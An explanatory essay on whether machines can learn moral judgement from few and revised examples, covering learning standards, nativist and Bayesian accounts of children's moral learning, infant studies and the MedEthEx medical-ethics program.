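# Can machines learn moral judgement from limited and revised experience?

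## What would it mean for a machine to learn moral judgement?

Moral judgement is the ability to tell what is right, wrong, permitted or required, including in situations one has not met before. Machine ethics is the field that tries to give computers and robots some form of this ability. Engineers can write moral rules into a program or have it learn from examples of good and bad conduct. Learning from examples is difficult because the examples are few compared with the situations they have to cover, and some later turn out to be wrong or out of date. People seem to overcome this difficulty in childhood.

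A four-year-old boy pulls a toy truck out of another child's hands. His father tells him off and says we don't take things from people. A few days later the boy sees his baby sister holding a kitchen knife. He takes it from her while she screams, and his father tells him he did the right thing.

Most children cope with this, though it is not obvious how. The boy heard one verdict about one truck, but his father expects him to leave dolls and sandwiches alone too. The knife case then conflicted with that lesson, so the boy had to revise it. He may have decided that knives are an exception, or that babies are, or that the rule was always about hurting people. When he gets the next case right, an onlooker might still wonder whether he understands why it is right or has only learned to guess what his father will say. A machine that learns from examples faces the same three problems.

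### Limited and revised experience

Experience can be limited because the cases are few, because they cover a narrow range, or because the learner gets little feedback on them, and any of these limits can occur without the others. The boy has few cases. A program with ten thousand reports of quarrels over toys at one nursery has plenty of cases, but they may be no help when two adults quarrel over a will. Feedback can be scarce even when experience is broad. The boy did hundreds of things to other people that week and his father commented on perhaps a dozen, and a sharp "no" left him to guess whether the trouble was the grabbing, the truck or the noise. Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot, roughly speaking, exceed the number of them. His example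 is a child who has to discover the text of a poem by Twenty Questions and receives a blow for every "no".

Experience can also be revised in several ways. The knife is new evidence, so the verdict on the truck stands and the boy now has two cases to fit together. If his father instead finds out that the truck was the boy's own and the other child had taken it first, the original verdict was a mistake and the boy should stop learning from it. If the nursery decides that all toys belong to everyone from Monday, the scolding was correct at the time but is a poor guide from then on. The father might also change his mind without learning anything new, concluding that he was hard on a tired child because he wanted to impress the other parents. A learner that simply averages each of these in with its earlier cases will cope with the knife but probably mishandle the others.

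### How a machine learns from examples

*The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) defines machine learning as the improvement of a machine's performance of a task through experience. In supervised learning, the simplest arrangement, the experience is a set of training cases. Each case is a description of a situation with a label, such as "takes toy truck, other child objects: wrong". The program starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, which it uses to produce a verdict from each description. The error is the gap between the verdict and the label. After each case, a standard procedure adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In reinforcement learning, the program has no labels and receives only a reward signal after it acts, which is closer to the boy's position.

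A low error on the training cases proves little, since a program could achieve it by storing them. Engineers want the program to generalise, which means applying what it learned from some cases to others it has not seen. So they hold some cases back from training and test the program on those. More reports from the same nursery make a mild test. The case of the adults with the will is out of distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training cases, so a program that did well on the nursery reports may do badly on it.

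Examples alone cannot settle how a learner should generalise. Suppose that whenever somebody takes something, the boy notices whether the object is dangerous, whether the holder protests, and whether the holder is a baby. That gives eight kinds of situation, and 256 possible rules for marking each of the eight right or wrong. The two verdicts he has heard rule out three quarters of these, leaving 64. Now suppose a classmate his own age is waving a knife and won't let go. Taking the knife is right under 32 of the remaining rules and wrong under the other 32. The rules split evenly in the same way for every kind of situation on which he has heard no verdict.

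A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its examples equally well. It could be a preference for simple rules or a tendency to give danger a lot of weight. One common source of inductive bias is a prior, which is what the learner expects before it sees those examples.

People appear to bring a good deal to learning before they see any examples. In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling discuss an argument that Lake and colleagues made about the video game *Frostbite*. The learning programs of the time needed hundreds of hours of play to reach a level that most people reach in minutes. Lake and colleagues credited the human advantage to "start-up software", the biases that people bring to the game. They also conceded that millions of years of evolution had shaped human learning, and that this could be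 counted as training. The same point applies to moral learning, because the number of examples a learner needs depends on what it starts with.

Developers first pretrain a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having it predict a very large body of text piece by piece and adjusting it when its predictions are wrong. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which might include good answers to moral questions.

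### Three standards for a moral machine

Someone has to decide whether the training worked. Allen, Smit and Wallach noted early on, in *Artificial Morality*, that different strategies for building moral machines call for different criteria of success. At least three criteria are in use.

The least demanding standard is the verdict standard, which requires the machine's verdicts to match the ones people give. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a version called the Moral Turing Test in 2000, which Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe in *Why Machine Ethics?* An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with every identifying detail removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance would allow. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations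 of language models also look primarily at whether the models can match human judgements. A machine that meets the verdict standard has moral performance, meaning that it gives morally appropriate answers or acts appropriately, by whatever process, but only to the extent that the human verdicts are right. Allen, Varner and Zinser anticipated this problem and warned that being indistinguishable from a human might be too low a bar.

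The reasons standard requires moral competence, which means producing morally appropriate answers or actions because of the considerations that make them appropriate. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), a 2026 paper by Haas and colleagues also distinguished this from merely producing appropriate answers or actions. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. In the example of the baby and the knife, the machine has to identify the blade and the holder's age as relevant and give them more weight than the screaming. If the description mentions only "a knife", the machine may also need to ask whether it is plastic.

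The agency standard requires the machine to be a moral agent itself, answerable for what it does. The father blames the boy for the truck, but nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, as Allen, Wallach and Smit point out, although people may well blame its designers. *Moral competence* sometimes has this stronger meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of the term that requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and current language models do not have competence in that sense. Much of the argument over artificial moral agents has been about this standard. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) objects that it has focused on free will, human-like rationality and consciousness, which are so hard to define in computational terms that the debate is of little use to system designers.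 Allen, Wallach and Smit set the question aside for the same practical reason. They wanted machines that act *as if* they were moral agents, and they disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind.

An invented case shows how easy it is to miss the gap between the verdict standard and the reasons standard. A nursery wants a program that sorts incident reports into acceptable and unacceptable takings. The staff have written and labelled a thousand reports, always using "snatched" when they disapproved and "took" when they didn't. The program learns to rely on that one word because this is the quickest way to reduce its error. The engineers then test it on 200 reports they had held back, and its labels match the staff's on all of them.

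By the verdict standard, the program could hardly do better. Then a new member of staff reports that a boy snatched a knife from his baby sister, and the program returns "unacceptable". She reports that an older girl quietly took a smaller child's lunch every day for a month, and it returns "acceptable". The program had learned how one group of writers shows disapproval, and it generalised that well, but what it learned had nothing to do with taking. Similar trouble has come up with a real research program, Delphi, which gave moral verdicts on whatever users typed in. Colin Allen recalled in an interview with the Carnegie Council that Delphi called it wrong to mash potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, while users could get it to call genocide acceptable as a way to save some number of people.

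The reasons standard matters in practice even to someone who only wants machines to behave well, whether or not machines have minds. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy came close to saying that reasons are unnecessary in a comment on Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). He wrote that a machine need only pick the most appropriate option in each situation. It need not follow principles or have the concept of appropriateness, and we need not expect it to regret duties it could not perform. But Dancy also stressed that a very slight difference between two situations can change what is appropriate, which makes even this demand hard to meet. Nobody can test a machine on every situation, so if small differences can change the answer, a clean record on 200 cases is good evidence about the next one only when the testers have some idea what produced the record.

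Meeting the reasons standard does not guarantee meeting the verdict standard, either. A person in a slaveholding town who condemned slavery for good reasons would have disagreed with most of the neighbours' verdicts on it.

### Where the question comes from

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics* (about 350 BC), already distinguished right verdicts from right reasons. A person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or with prompting, but he is a grammarian only when he produces it from his own knowledge of grammar. Aristotle required more for virtue. The agent must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. These conditions meet much of the agency standard.

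In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people learn moral judgement by habituation. They become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Throwing a stone upwards ten thousand times won't train it to rise, but people are by nature able to acquire the virtues (a modern reader may think of inductive bias). Practice can also go wrong. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, so pupils need teachers. In Book 6, Aristotle turns to practical wisdom, the ability to see what one should do in a particular case. He observes that young people can become excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with particulars, which takes years. He would therefore probably have doubted that anyone, human or not, could get far in morals on limited experience.

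Turing's 1950 paper applied the idea of an upbringing to machines, proposing a program that simulates a child's mind and is then educated, instead of one that simulates an adult's. Turing guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Lake and colleagues later argued nearly the reverse. He expected the machine to need about as much teaching as a human child. Rewards and punishments would be part of the teaching, but because they carry so little information, the teacher would also need "unemotional" channels, such as orders in a symbolic language. Turing tried some of this on a simple child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what happens inside it, and that learned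 processes never give completely certain results, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them. Both remarks still hold. Turing's aim was a machine that could hold a conversation, and doing homework is about the closest his examples come to a duty.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen applied the question to ethics in a series of articles and then in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. They called an approach top-down if it starts from an explicit moral theory and turns it into rules for the system to obey. A bottom-up approach starts from data on how people behave and uses learning or simulated evolution to find suitable responses. Both had weaknesses. In their 2006 article with Iva Smit, they pointed out that moral principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that an act has unlimited consequences, which no computer could finish adding up. Raising a machine the way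 one raises a child might be the most feasible route, but the method is not very reliable with children. Wallach and Allen concluded that a worthwhile system would have to be a hybrid, combining fast learned responses with some capacity for top-down reflection on them.

Dancy leaned towards learning. He doubted that people use moral principles at all, and thought that connectionist machines, now better known as neural networks, might learn from previous cases much as children do under guidance. If engineers could copy the changes that learning makes in one machine to another, they could transfer practical competence whole, which would give machines an advantage over humans, who each have to acquire it separately. Berberich and Diepold later connected machine learning to Aristotle's view that virtue improves through experience. Machine learning also improves performance through experience,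 so a virtuous machine looks possible if one equates performing the task with acting virtuously. That is a large assumption, since Aristotle himself refused to equate doing just acts with being just.

For a long time, there were few machines on which to test these proposals. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, write that until recently people expected machines to gain moral understanding from a programmed theory, from studying people's choices, or from some undiscovered counterpart of human moral learning, a possibility for which they cite the philosopher Peter Railton. Developers instead pretrained models on internet text, then fine-tuned them on instructions and human feedback, which Zhu and Lazar think was enough to produce at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning.

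## How do people learn moral rules from so few examples?

Suppose a father scolds his son only for things the boy does himself, such as snatching a toy truck, and never tells him whether he must also stop other children from snatching. Like most people, the boy will probably grow up thinking that taking a toy is worse than standing by while somebody else takes one. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Some researchers believe that children are born with the principles behind such distinctions, and others believe that children infer them from being scolded. The answer matters to an engineer who wants a machine to learn from a handful of cases, because it affects how much to build in beforehand.

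### The argument for an innate moral grammar

The case for innate principles borrows from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Children hear a messy sample of sentences, though one that runs to millions of words, and end up able to judge sentences unlike any in the sample. Chomsky concluded that they must be born knowing something about grammar. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, the stimulus being whatever the child hears. The philosopher Susan Dwyer made a moral version of it in 1999, and John Mikhail, a philosopher and legal scholar, developed another in *Universal moral grammar* (2007). It runs roughly like this:

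1. Adults, and even young children, judge acts by fine distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and allowing it.
2. They apply these distinctions to cases they have never met, so they must have principles and can't be looking up stored verdicts.
3. The instruction and correction that children receive do not contain these principles.
4. No known way of learning leads from that instruction to those principles.
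5. So children probably bring at least some of the principles with them.

How much there is to explain depends on what children know. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, a reply to his critic Chandra Sripada, Mikhail argues that the moral knowledge of even young children resembles a well-developed legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency. He accuses Sripada of assuming that children only have to learn rules like "share your toys" and "don't hit other children", which would pose no puzzle, since parents say such things all day.

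Much of Mikhail's evidence comes from trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Most also think the bystander may not push a man off a footbridge to stop it, although this too would kill one person to save five. Mikhail explains a very large class of such judgements with two legal rules that he thinks people know without being able to state them. One prohibits intentional battery. The other is the principle of double effect, which, roughly, permits an act with a harmful side effect if the agent foresees the harm without intending it and the good is large enough.

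Few parents teach their children the principle of double effect. Even opponents of Mikhail's conclusion accept that children get little explicit moral teaching. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, in which parents rarely gave explicit instruction about moral rules and, when they did, mostly said "no!" or "don't!".

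The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, because it is a claim about what nobody has found. Mikhail rules out explicit instruction and every known process of imitation, internalisation and socialisation. Dwyer had been careful to say that the appeal to instruction fails without a detailed account of how children get from their parents' commands to moral rules. Such an account would remove a main reason for thinking the principles are innate, though it would not prove that they are learned. Mikhail concludes cautiously that the evidence gives "at least modest support" to the idea of an innate moral faculty. Nativists also need to explain development, as Dwyer, Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser acknowledged in *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010), because a child born with some principles still has to grow into an adult with a particular morality.

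### How three scoldings can favour one rule

The philosopher Shaun Nichols has tried to supply the missing account of learning. His main tool is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. When there are two rules to choose between, a narrow one and a wide one, it says:

P(narrow | evidence) / P(wide | evidence) = [P(narrow) / P(wide)] × [P(evidence | narrow) / P(evidence | wide)]

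The left-hand side is the odds on the narrow rule given the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior odds. The last term is the probability of the evidence under the narrow rule divided by its probability under the wide rule.

Suppose there are four ways to get a toy off another child: snatching it, sneaking it away, tricking the child out of it and threatening the child. The narrow rule forbids the boy to do any of these. The wide rule also forbids him to stand by while another child does any of them, so it covers eight kinds of act. He starts out thinking the two rules equally likely. Over a month his father scolds him three times, first for snatching, then for tricking, then for snatching again. If each scolding is equally likely to be for any kind of act the true rule forbids, the probability of this sequence is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and 1/8 × 1/8 ×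 1/8, or 1/512, under the wide rule. The odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule, which gives it a probability of about 89%.

Both rules fit all three scoldings, but the wide rule becomes less probable because it made scoldings for standing by just as likely, and none came. This is an example of the size principle, which says that when one hypothesis is nested inside another and both fit the evidence, the smaller one becomes more probable relative to the larger. Joshua May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) illustrates the principle with dice. A friend who owns dice with six to ten sides picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, never getting more than five. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but it would be quite a coincidence if the ten-sided one did. By the arithmetic above, the six-sided die is about 460 times as probable as the ten-sided one.

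The boy left with 64 equally good rules about taking things now has a reason to prefer some to others, and he did not need anyone to tell him what the rule leaves out. Partington and colleagues compare this with learning the word "dog", which children do without a list of everything that is not a dog.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argued that the size principle, taken from research on word learning, can explain how children use scant and ambiguous evidence to arrive at narrower readings of rules than a utilitarian would. A utilitarian rule about promise-breaking would require everyone to keep the total number of broken promises down. The ordinary rule only requires people to keep their own promises, and one's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises. Participants who saw a single sample violation of a new rule, in which somebody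 intentionally caused the forbidden outcome, inferred that the rule was act-based, meaning that it prohibited producing the outcome but not allowing it.

Nichols treats double effect in the same way. In May's illustration, one child makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, and another sets off the fire alarm and makes a classmate cry as a side effect. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a learner who has heard complaints only about intended harms will lean towards a rule against intending harm. If this is right, children can learn a principle that looked far too subtle for them through a general habit of reasoning that isn't specific to morals.

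The arithmetic assumes that the father's scoldings fall evenly over whatever the rule forbids. Real fathers scold less evenly, because snatching is loud and standing by is easy to miss. If the father notices only his son's actions, he will scold only for those under either rule. The three scoldings are then equally probable under both rules, and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

Children also have to learn wide rules. May points out that many wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols's account allows for this because learners widen a rule when the evidence counts against the narrow reading. Suppose the boy assumes that one scolding in twenty is a mistake, and that mistakes are equally likely for each of the eight kinds of act. The three scoldings then favour the narrow rule by about 7.4 to 1. A fourth, for standing by, shifts the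 odds to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the wide rule. If his father later apologises for the fourth, the boy can drop it and return to 7.4 to 1, but only if he remembers the individual scoldings and not just the rule he ended up with.

### Learning what rules are usually like

In the nursery case, a single example would move the odds only to 2 to 1. So the size principle probably doesn't fully explain why participants settled on an act-based rule after one violation, unless they thought the alternative was much wider. They seem to have expected an act-based rule before they saw any examples.

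That expectation could be innate. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that it could instead be an overhypothesis, a term they take from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An overhypothesis is a belief about what hypotheses of some kind are generally like. If you open a bag of marbles and find them all red, then a second bag that is all blue and a third that is all green, one yellow marble from a fourth bag is enough to guess that the rest are yellow, because you have learned that each bag holds a single colour. Similarly, a child who has learned dozens of rules, nearly all about what he himself may do, will expect the next one to be of that type.

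Ayars and Nichols ran three studies to test whether they could shift the expectation. In one, participants learned either three act-based rules or three "consequence-based" rules, which prohibited allowing an outcome, and then tried to work out a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. In another study, participants who had seen three consequence-based rules were more likely to expect another than those who had seen only one. In the last, participants who had seen examples of laws that punish accidents were more likely to read a new rule as covering accidents too.

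A few rules in a laboratory were thus enough to shift a habit that the participants had presumably had for years. This does not show that the habit came from experience. A nativist could say that people are born with a default setting that experience can change, much as linguists in Chomsky's tradition have described children as setting the parameters of an innate grammar. Ayars and Nichols claim only that the bias might be acquired as an overhypothesis. Even that possibility weakens the fourth premise of the nativist argument, which requires that no such route exist.

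Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), extended this kind of explanation to other features of morality, including the assumption that people may do whatever no rule forbids. If a teacher who knows the rules and wants to help lists only prohibitions, a learner can infer that anything not listed is presumably allowed. Nichols also thinks that people use how much others disagree about a rule to decide whether it is universal. May reports his comparison with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month and assumes this is true everywhere. When she then sees films in which July is in the summer, she could make sense of both by concluding that the seasons depend on where you are. Similarly, people may conclude that "don't marry your cousin" holds only relative to some standards, while the near-universal agreement about stealing suggests a rule for everyone.

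### Who a rule applies to

Many rules apply only to some people. For example, cashiers may take money out of the till but customers may not. A popular explanation of how children learn such rules is that they have a tribal bias, so once they notice a group, they assume its members must follow its habits. Steven Roberts and colleagues told children about two made-up groups, Hibbles, who eat red berries, and Glerks, who eat purple ones. Most children aged 3 to 12 said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries.

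Partington and colleagues thought that statistical learning could explain how people decide whom a rule covers, without a tribal bias. The hypothesis that a rule applies to one group is nested inside the hypothesis that it applies to everyone, so the size principle should favour the smaller group when the evidence supports it. They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8 violations of an unfamiliar rule by members of one of two unfamiliar groups, and asked whether the rule also applied to the other group. The answers of the adults and the 7- and 8-year-olds followed the statistical evidence. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody, regardless of the evidence.

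The youngest children leaned towards the inclusive reading, which counts against an automatic tribal bias because they should have shown that bias most clearly. Adults and children also chose the inclusive reading more often than a Bayesian model with no initial preference would have. But the result is also hard to explain on the statistical account. Children seem to grasp some subtle points about rules by the age of three, and if they do so by statistical inference, it is odd that most 5-year-olds failed to use it here. Their open-ended answers did show some sensitivity to the evidence, so perhaps the task was too hard for them.

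### How much other people count

Rules about snatching don't tell a child what to do when two people's interests conflict and no rule covers the case. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a mathematical model of how people might learn to make these trade-offs. In their model, a person's moral theory is a set of weights on other people's welfare. Put simply, the value of an outcome to a girl called Ada is

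U(Ada) = W(Ada) + a × U(brother) + b × U(stranger) + …

where W is her own welfare, U is a person's overall utility, and a and b are the weights she gives to the other people. The definition is recursive, since her brother's utility may in turn include a share of somebody else's.

An onlooker can infer the weights from Ada's choices. Suppose Ada has a sweet that is worth 3 units of welfare to her and would be worth 5 to anyone else. If she gives it to her brother, then 5a must be more than 3, so a is above 0.6. If she refuses to give it to a stranger, b is probably below 0.6. Real choices are noisier, so the model infers probabilities rather than sharp limits.

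It is also hierarchical, meaning it learns at several levels at once. How much weight Ada gives her brother is evidence about how much she gives relatives in general, which is in turn evidence about what the people around her consider normal. A child who watches her for an afternoon can therefore predict how she will treat a cousin neither of them has met. The child couldn't do this by copying Ada, because she hasn't yet interacted with the cousin. The overhypothesis about marbles works in the same way, with the individual bags at one level and the general belief about bags at the level above.

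A learner can know what Ada values without sharing her values, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added two mechanisms for how learners set their own weights. In external alignment, learners move their weights towards those of the people they care about. This alone would only average the values already present in a society, so it can't explain how a generation comes to value people whom hardly any of its parents valued. In internal alignment, learners adjust their general weights to fit their feelings about particular individuals. If someone who cares little for foreigners becomes close to one, her feelings for that person conflict with the low weight she gives foreigners. She can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to foreigners in general, which changes how she values millions of people she has never met.

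May thinks something like this happened with American attitudes to gay people. Polls show that these changed across age groups, ethnicities and denominations, so the arrival of a new generation explains little of the change. He suggests that when relatives and colleagues came out, people already loved and respected them, and could not reconcile this with rejecting other gay people. He uses the example as an objection to Nichols's account, in which learners mostly take in what parents and society count as a violation. On May's account, people revised a general view because it clashed with a particular one, without any new ruling from an authority. This is close to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree.

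Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored the model in simulations and describe it as a first attempt, oversimplified in some respects. Their work is therefore better evidence that a learner could solve the problem this way than that children do. The learner has to infer how much weight to give to whom, but it does not start as a blank slate, because the model assumes that all humans share the capacity and inclination to give other people some weight.

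### Intuition and upbringing

Nichols and Kleiman-Weiner both treat moral learning mostly as inference from what other people say and do. The philosopher Peter Railton has drawn attention to learning from how things turn out. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he describes feelings as part of a learning system. They embody expectations about what will go well or badly, and experience corrects those expectations when they are wrong. After enough correction, a person can have a sound intuition about a situation without knowing where it came from.

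Railton was responding to a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. People tend to condemn them but struggle to say why. Many readers took this as a sign that the reasons came after the judgement. Railton asks us to imagine siblings who instead play Russian roulette for fun and survive. It is sensible to condemn them because they took a terrible risk, even though they were lucky. People who condemn the siblings in Haidt's story might likewise be responding to a danger they have learned to sense but can't easily put into words. Even if so, intuitions learned this way may not deserve trust.

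There is now some direct evidence that people adjust their moral decisions to outcomes. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 people a series of realistic dilemmas in which following a moral rule led to one choice and weighing costs and benefits led to the other. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before facing the next dilemma. Over 13 choices they shifted towards whichever approach had been producing better consequences, and many of them appeared to be learning about the approach in general. They learned fast from few cases, but this learning was limited because it depended on the views they already had about which consequences were better.

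Nichols dismisses the idea that children learn their basic rules by trial and error. A parent who relied on it would be "sadistic", he writes, because the parent could simply tell the child the rule. May replies that instruction and trial and error probably both play a part. Parents tell their children not to lie but seldom mention the exceptions. Children learn these when nobody punishes a white lie, and when they are told one themselves and find that it didn't hurt much.

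The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that even learning theorists underrate how much children get from other people. In *Is Morality a Gadget?* (2021), she separates learning *about* others from learning *from* them. A child learns about his uncle when he works out that his uncle hates liars, and learns from him if he comes to hate lying himself because his uncle does. This doesn't require lessons, because adults constantly reveal their moral attitudes without meaning to. A mother's voice tightens when a certain neighbour comes up, or she says "sneaky" where she could have said "quiet". If Heyes is right, counting only explicit moral instruction greatly understates the stimulus that nativists call poor.

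In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), Heyes argues that people inherit general-purpose learning processes that many other animals share. On her account, each child develops explicit thinking about what is allowed or required by dealing with other people, using abilities such as reasoning and understanding minds. Culture therefore passes on some of the mental abilities for handling rules along with the rules themselves. A child raised without that kind of contact would lack some of these abilities as well as knowledge of the local rules.

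### What infants prefer

If people have an innate moral faculty, signs of it should appear before anyone has had much chance to teach them. For almost twenty years the main evidence has come from puppet shows. In the best-known version, a character tries to climb a hill while one puppet pushes it up and another pushes it down. The experimenters then see which puppet the infant reaches for. In *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents* (2018), Margoni and Surian combined the published and unpublished studies of this type and estimated that about two in three infants choose the puppet that helps, comforts or shares fairly.

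The hill study's result then failed to replicate when dozens of laboratories in the ManyBabies project ran the same procedure on hundreds of infants. Roughly half of the infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. The resulting paper, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, presents this as evidence against a preference for the helper in the hill scenario. The effect there may be weaker than earlier studies suggested, may appear later or may not exist. The failure prompted a new meta-analysis, *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, of 181 results from 4,036 infants.

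The evidence is stronger for a different show, in which a bear drops a ball and one rabbit returns it while another runs off with it. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) played this show to 24 infants over video calls. Of these, 22 looked longer at the rabbit that had helped, and the average looking time was about 10 seconds for the helper and 6.6 for the other rabbit. Woo and colleagues regard the overall preference for helpers as robust even counting the failed replications, which seems fair for the ball scenario but less certain for the hill scenario.

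Woo and colleagues also tested what happens when a rabbit is inconsistent. Some infants saw it help four times and then take the ball, and others saw the reverse. In one analysis, infants looked somewhat longer at the more helpful rabbit, but in another their looking was no different from chance, and only 27 of the 48 favoured it. They didn't seem to notice when the rabbit changed its behaviour. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no sign of a preference. Infants at eleven months cope badly with mixed evidence, which is most of the evidence people provide.

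In another set of experiments from 2026, *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, infants expected a helper to go on helping only when the recipient was the same. They may have been working out who cares about whom rather than judging the helper's character. Other studies have found that infants expect similar behaviour towards new recipients, so the question is unsettled.

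Even a solid preference for helpers would not show that infants have the principles Mikhail's theory requires. An infant can like the rabbit that returns the ball without distinguishing doing from allowing, let alone applying the principle of double effect. An eleven-month-old could also have learned the preference from months of people being helpful. The preference fits better with the more modest starting point in Kleiman-Weiner's model, some early responsiveness to how others fare, which nativists and most of their opponents could accept.

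### What a learner has to bring

The size principle only helps a learner choose between rules they can already conceive of. A child who couldn't tell doing from allowing couldn't prefer a rule that forbids only doing something to a rule that also forbids allowing it, and double effect makes sense only to someone who has the idea of an intention. So Nichols needs children to have a fair understanding of actions and minds before moral learning starts, but he denies that they also need principles specific to morality. A machine built on his account would need the same understanding, because if it received only the words "snatched" and "took", it couldn't learn a rule about intentions from any number of examples.

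The learner also needs some idea of how its examples were selected. A nursery's incident reports record what the staff saw and thought worth writing down. If a program treats them as a representative sample of everything the nursery forbids, it will conclude that quiet cruelty, which staff easily miss, is allowed, and each new report will strengthen that conclusion.

Learning from a few examples also depends on what the learner already knows or cares about. One violation was enough for the people in Nichols's experiment because they had already encountered so many other rules. A learner that had never encountered a rule would have no overhypothesis to draw on, and would need far more evidence or a stronger prior from some other source. Learning from outcomes, or from the people one loves, similarly requires that some outcomes or people already matter to the learner, or that a machine has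 something that serves the same function.

May suggests that comparing machines with children could test Nichols's theory. If AI systems do not learn moral rules under the conditions that children face, that might be evidence against it. Those conditions would be hard to match, however, and a machine could fail either because statistical learning is not enough or because it lacked what a three-year-old already knows about people.

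## Can a machine learn moral principles from a few dozen cases?

The researchers who built the early moral learning programs supplied by hand the kind of knowledge about harm and intention that children bring to learning moral rules. The programs only had to learn which consideration takes priority when two conflict, and a program can learn this from very few examples.

### Four patients

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on one kind of medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a doctor recommended, and the doctor can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final.

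The doctor in the dilemma has prima facie duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. The philosopher W. D. Ross used the term for duties that hold unless a stronger duty overrides them in the case at hand. He left conflicts between them to intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by calling the duty that supported it the most important one. They wanted a rule for settling the conflicts and hoped to extract it from cases on which ethicists agree.

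For each case, an ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. If trying again would probably prevent severe harm, it gets +2 for preventing harm and accepting the patient's decision gets −2. On autonomy, trying again always gets −1. Accepting gets +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, for instance because the patient is misinformed, in pain or irrationally afraid.

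MedEthEx learned from four cases in which a patient refuses treatment. The first patient will probably die of an infection without an antibiotic, which he refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs. The doctor should accept his refusal. The second has heard false rumours about a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus. His refusal isn't fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it too. The third has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The fourth has a large benign growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life, and he refuses simple surgery, apparently out of depression. The doctor should try again to persuade the third and fourth patients.

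Subtracting the wrong action's scores from the right action's gives three numbers per case:

| Case | Right action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Virus | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. Cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. Growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The obvious way to combine these numbers, adding them up with fixed positive weights *h*, *g* and *a* for the three duties, cannot fit the table. The cancer case requires 2*h* + 2*g* to be more than 2*a*, so *a* must be smaller than *h* + *g*. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be more than 4*h* + 4*g*, so *a* must be larger than *h* + *g*. This conflict is partly due to the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would fit all four cases.

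Anderson and colleagues used inductive logic programming instead, a method that searches for logical conditions that are true of every positive example and false of every negative one. The rows of the table were the positive examples, and the same rows with their signs reversed were the negative ones. Write H, G and A for the differences in preventing harm, doing good and autonomy. MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses is true:

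1. A is at least 3.
2. H is at least −1, G is at least −3 and A is at least −1.
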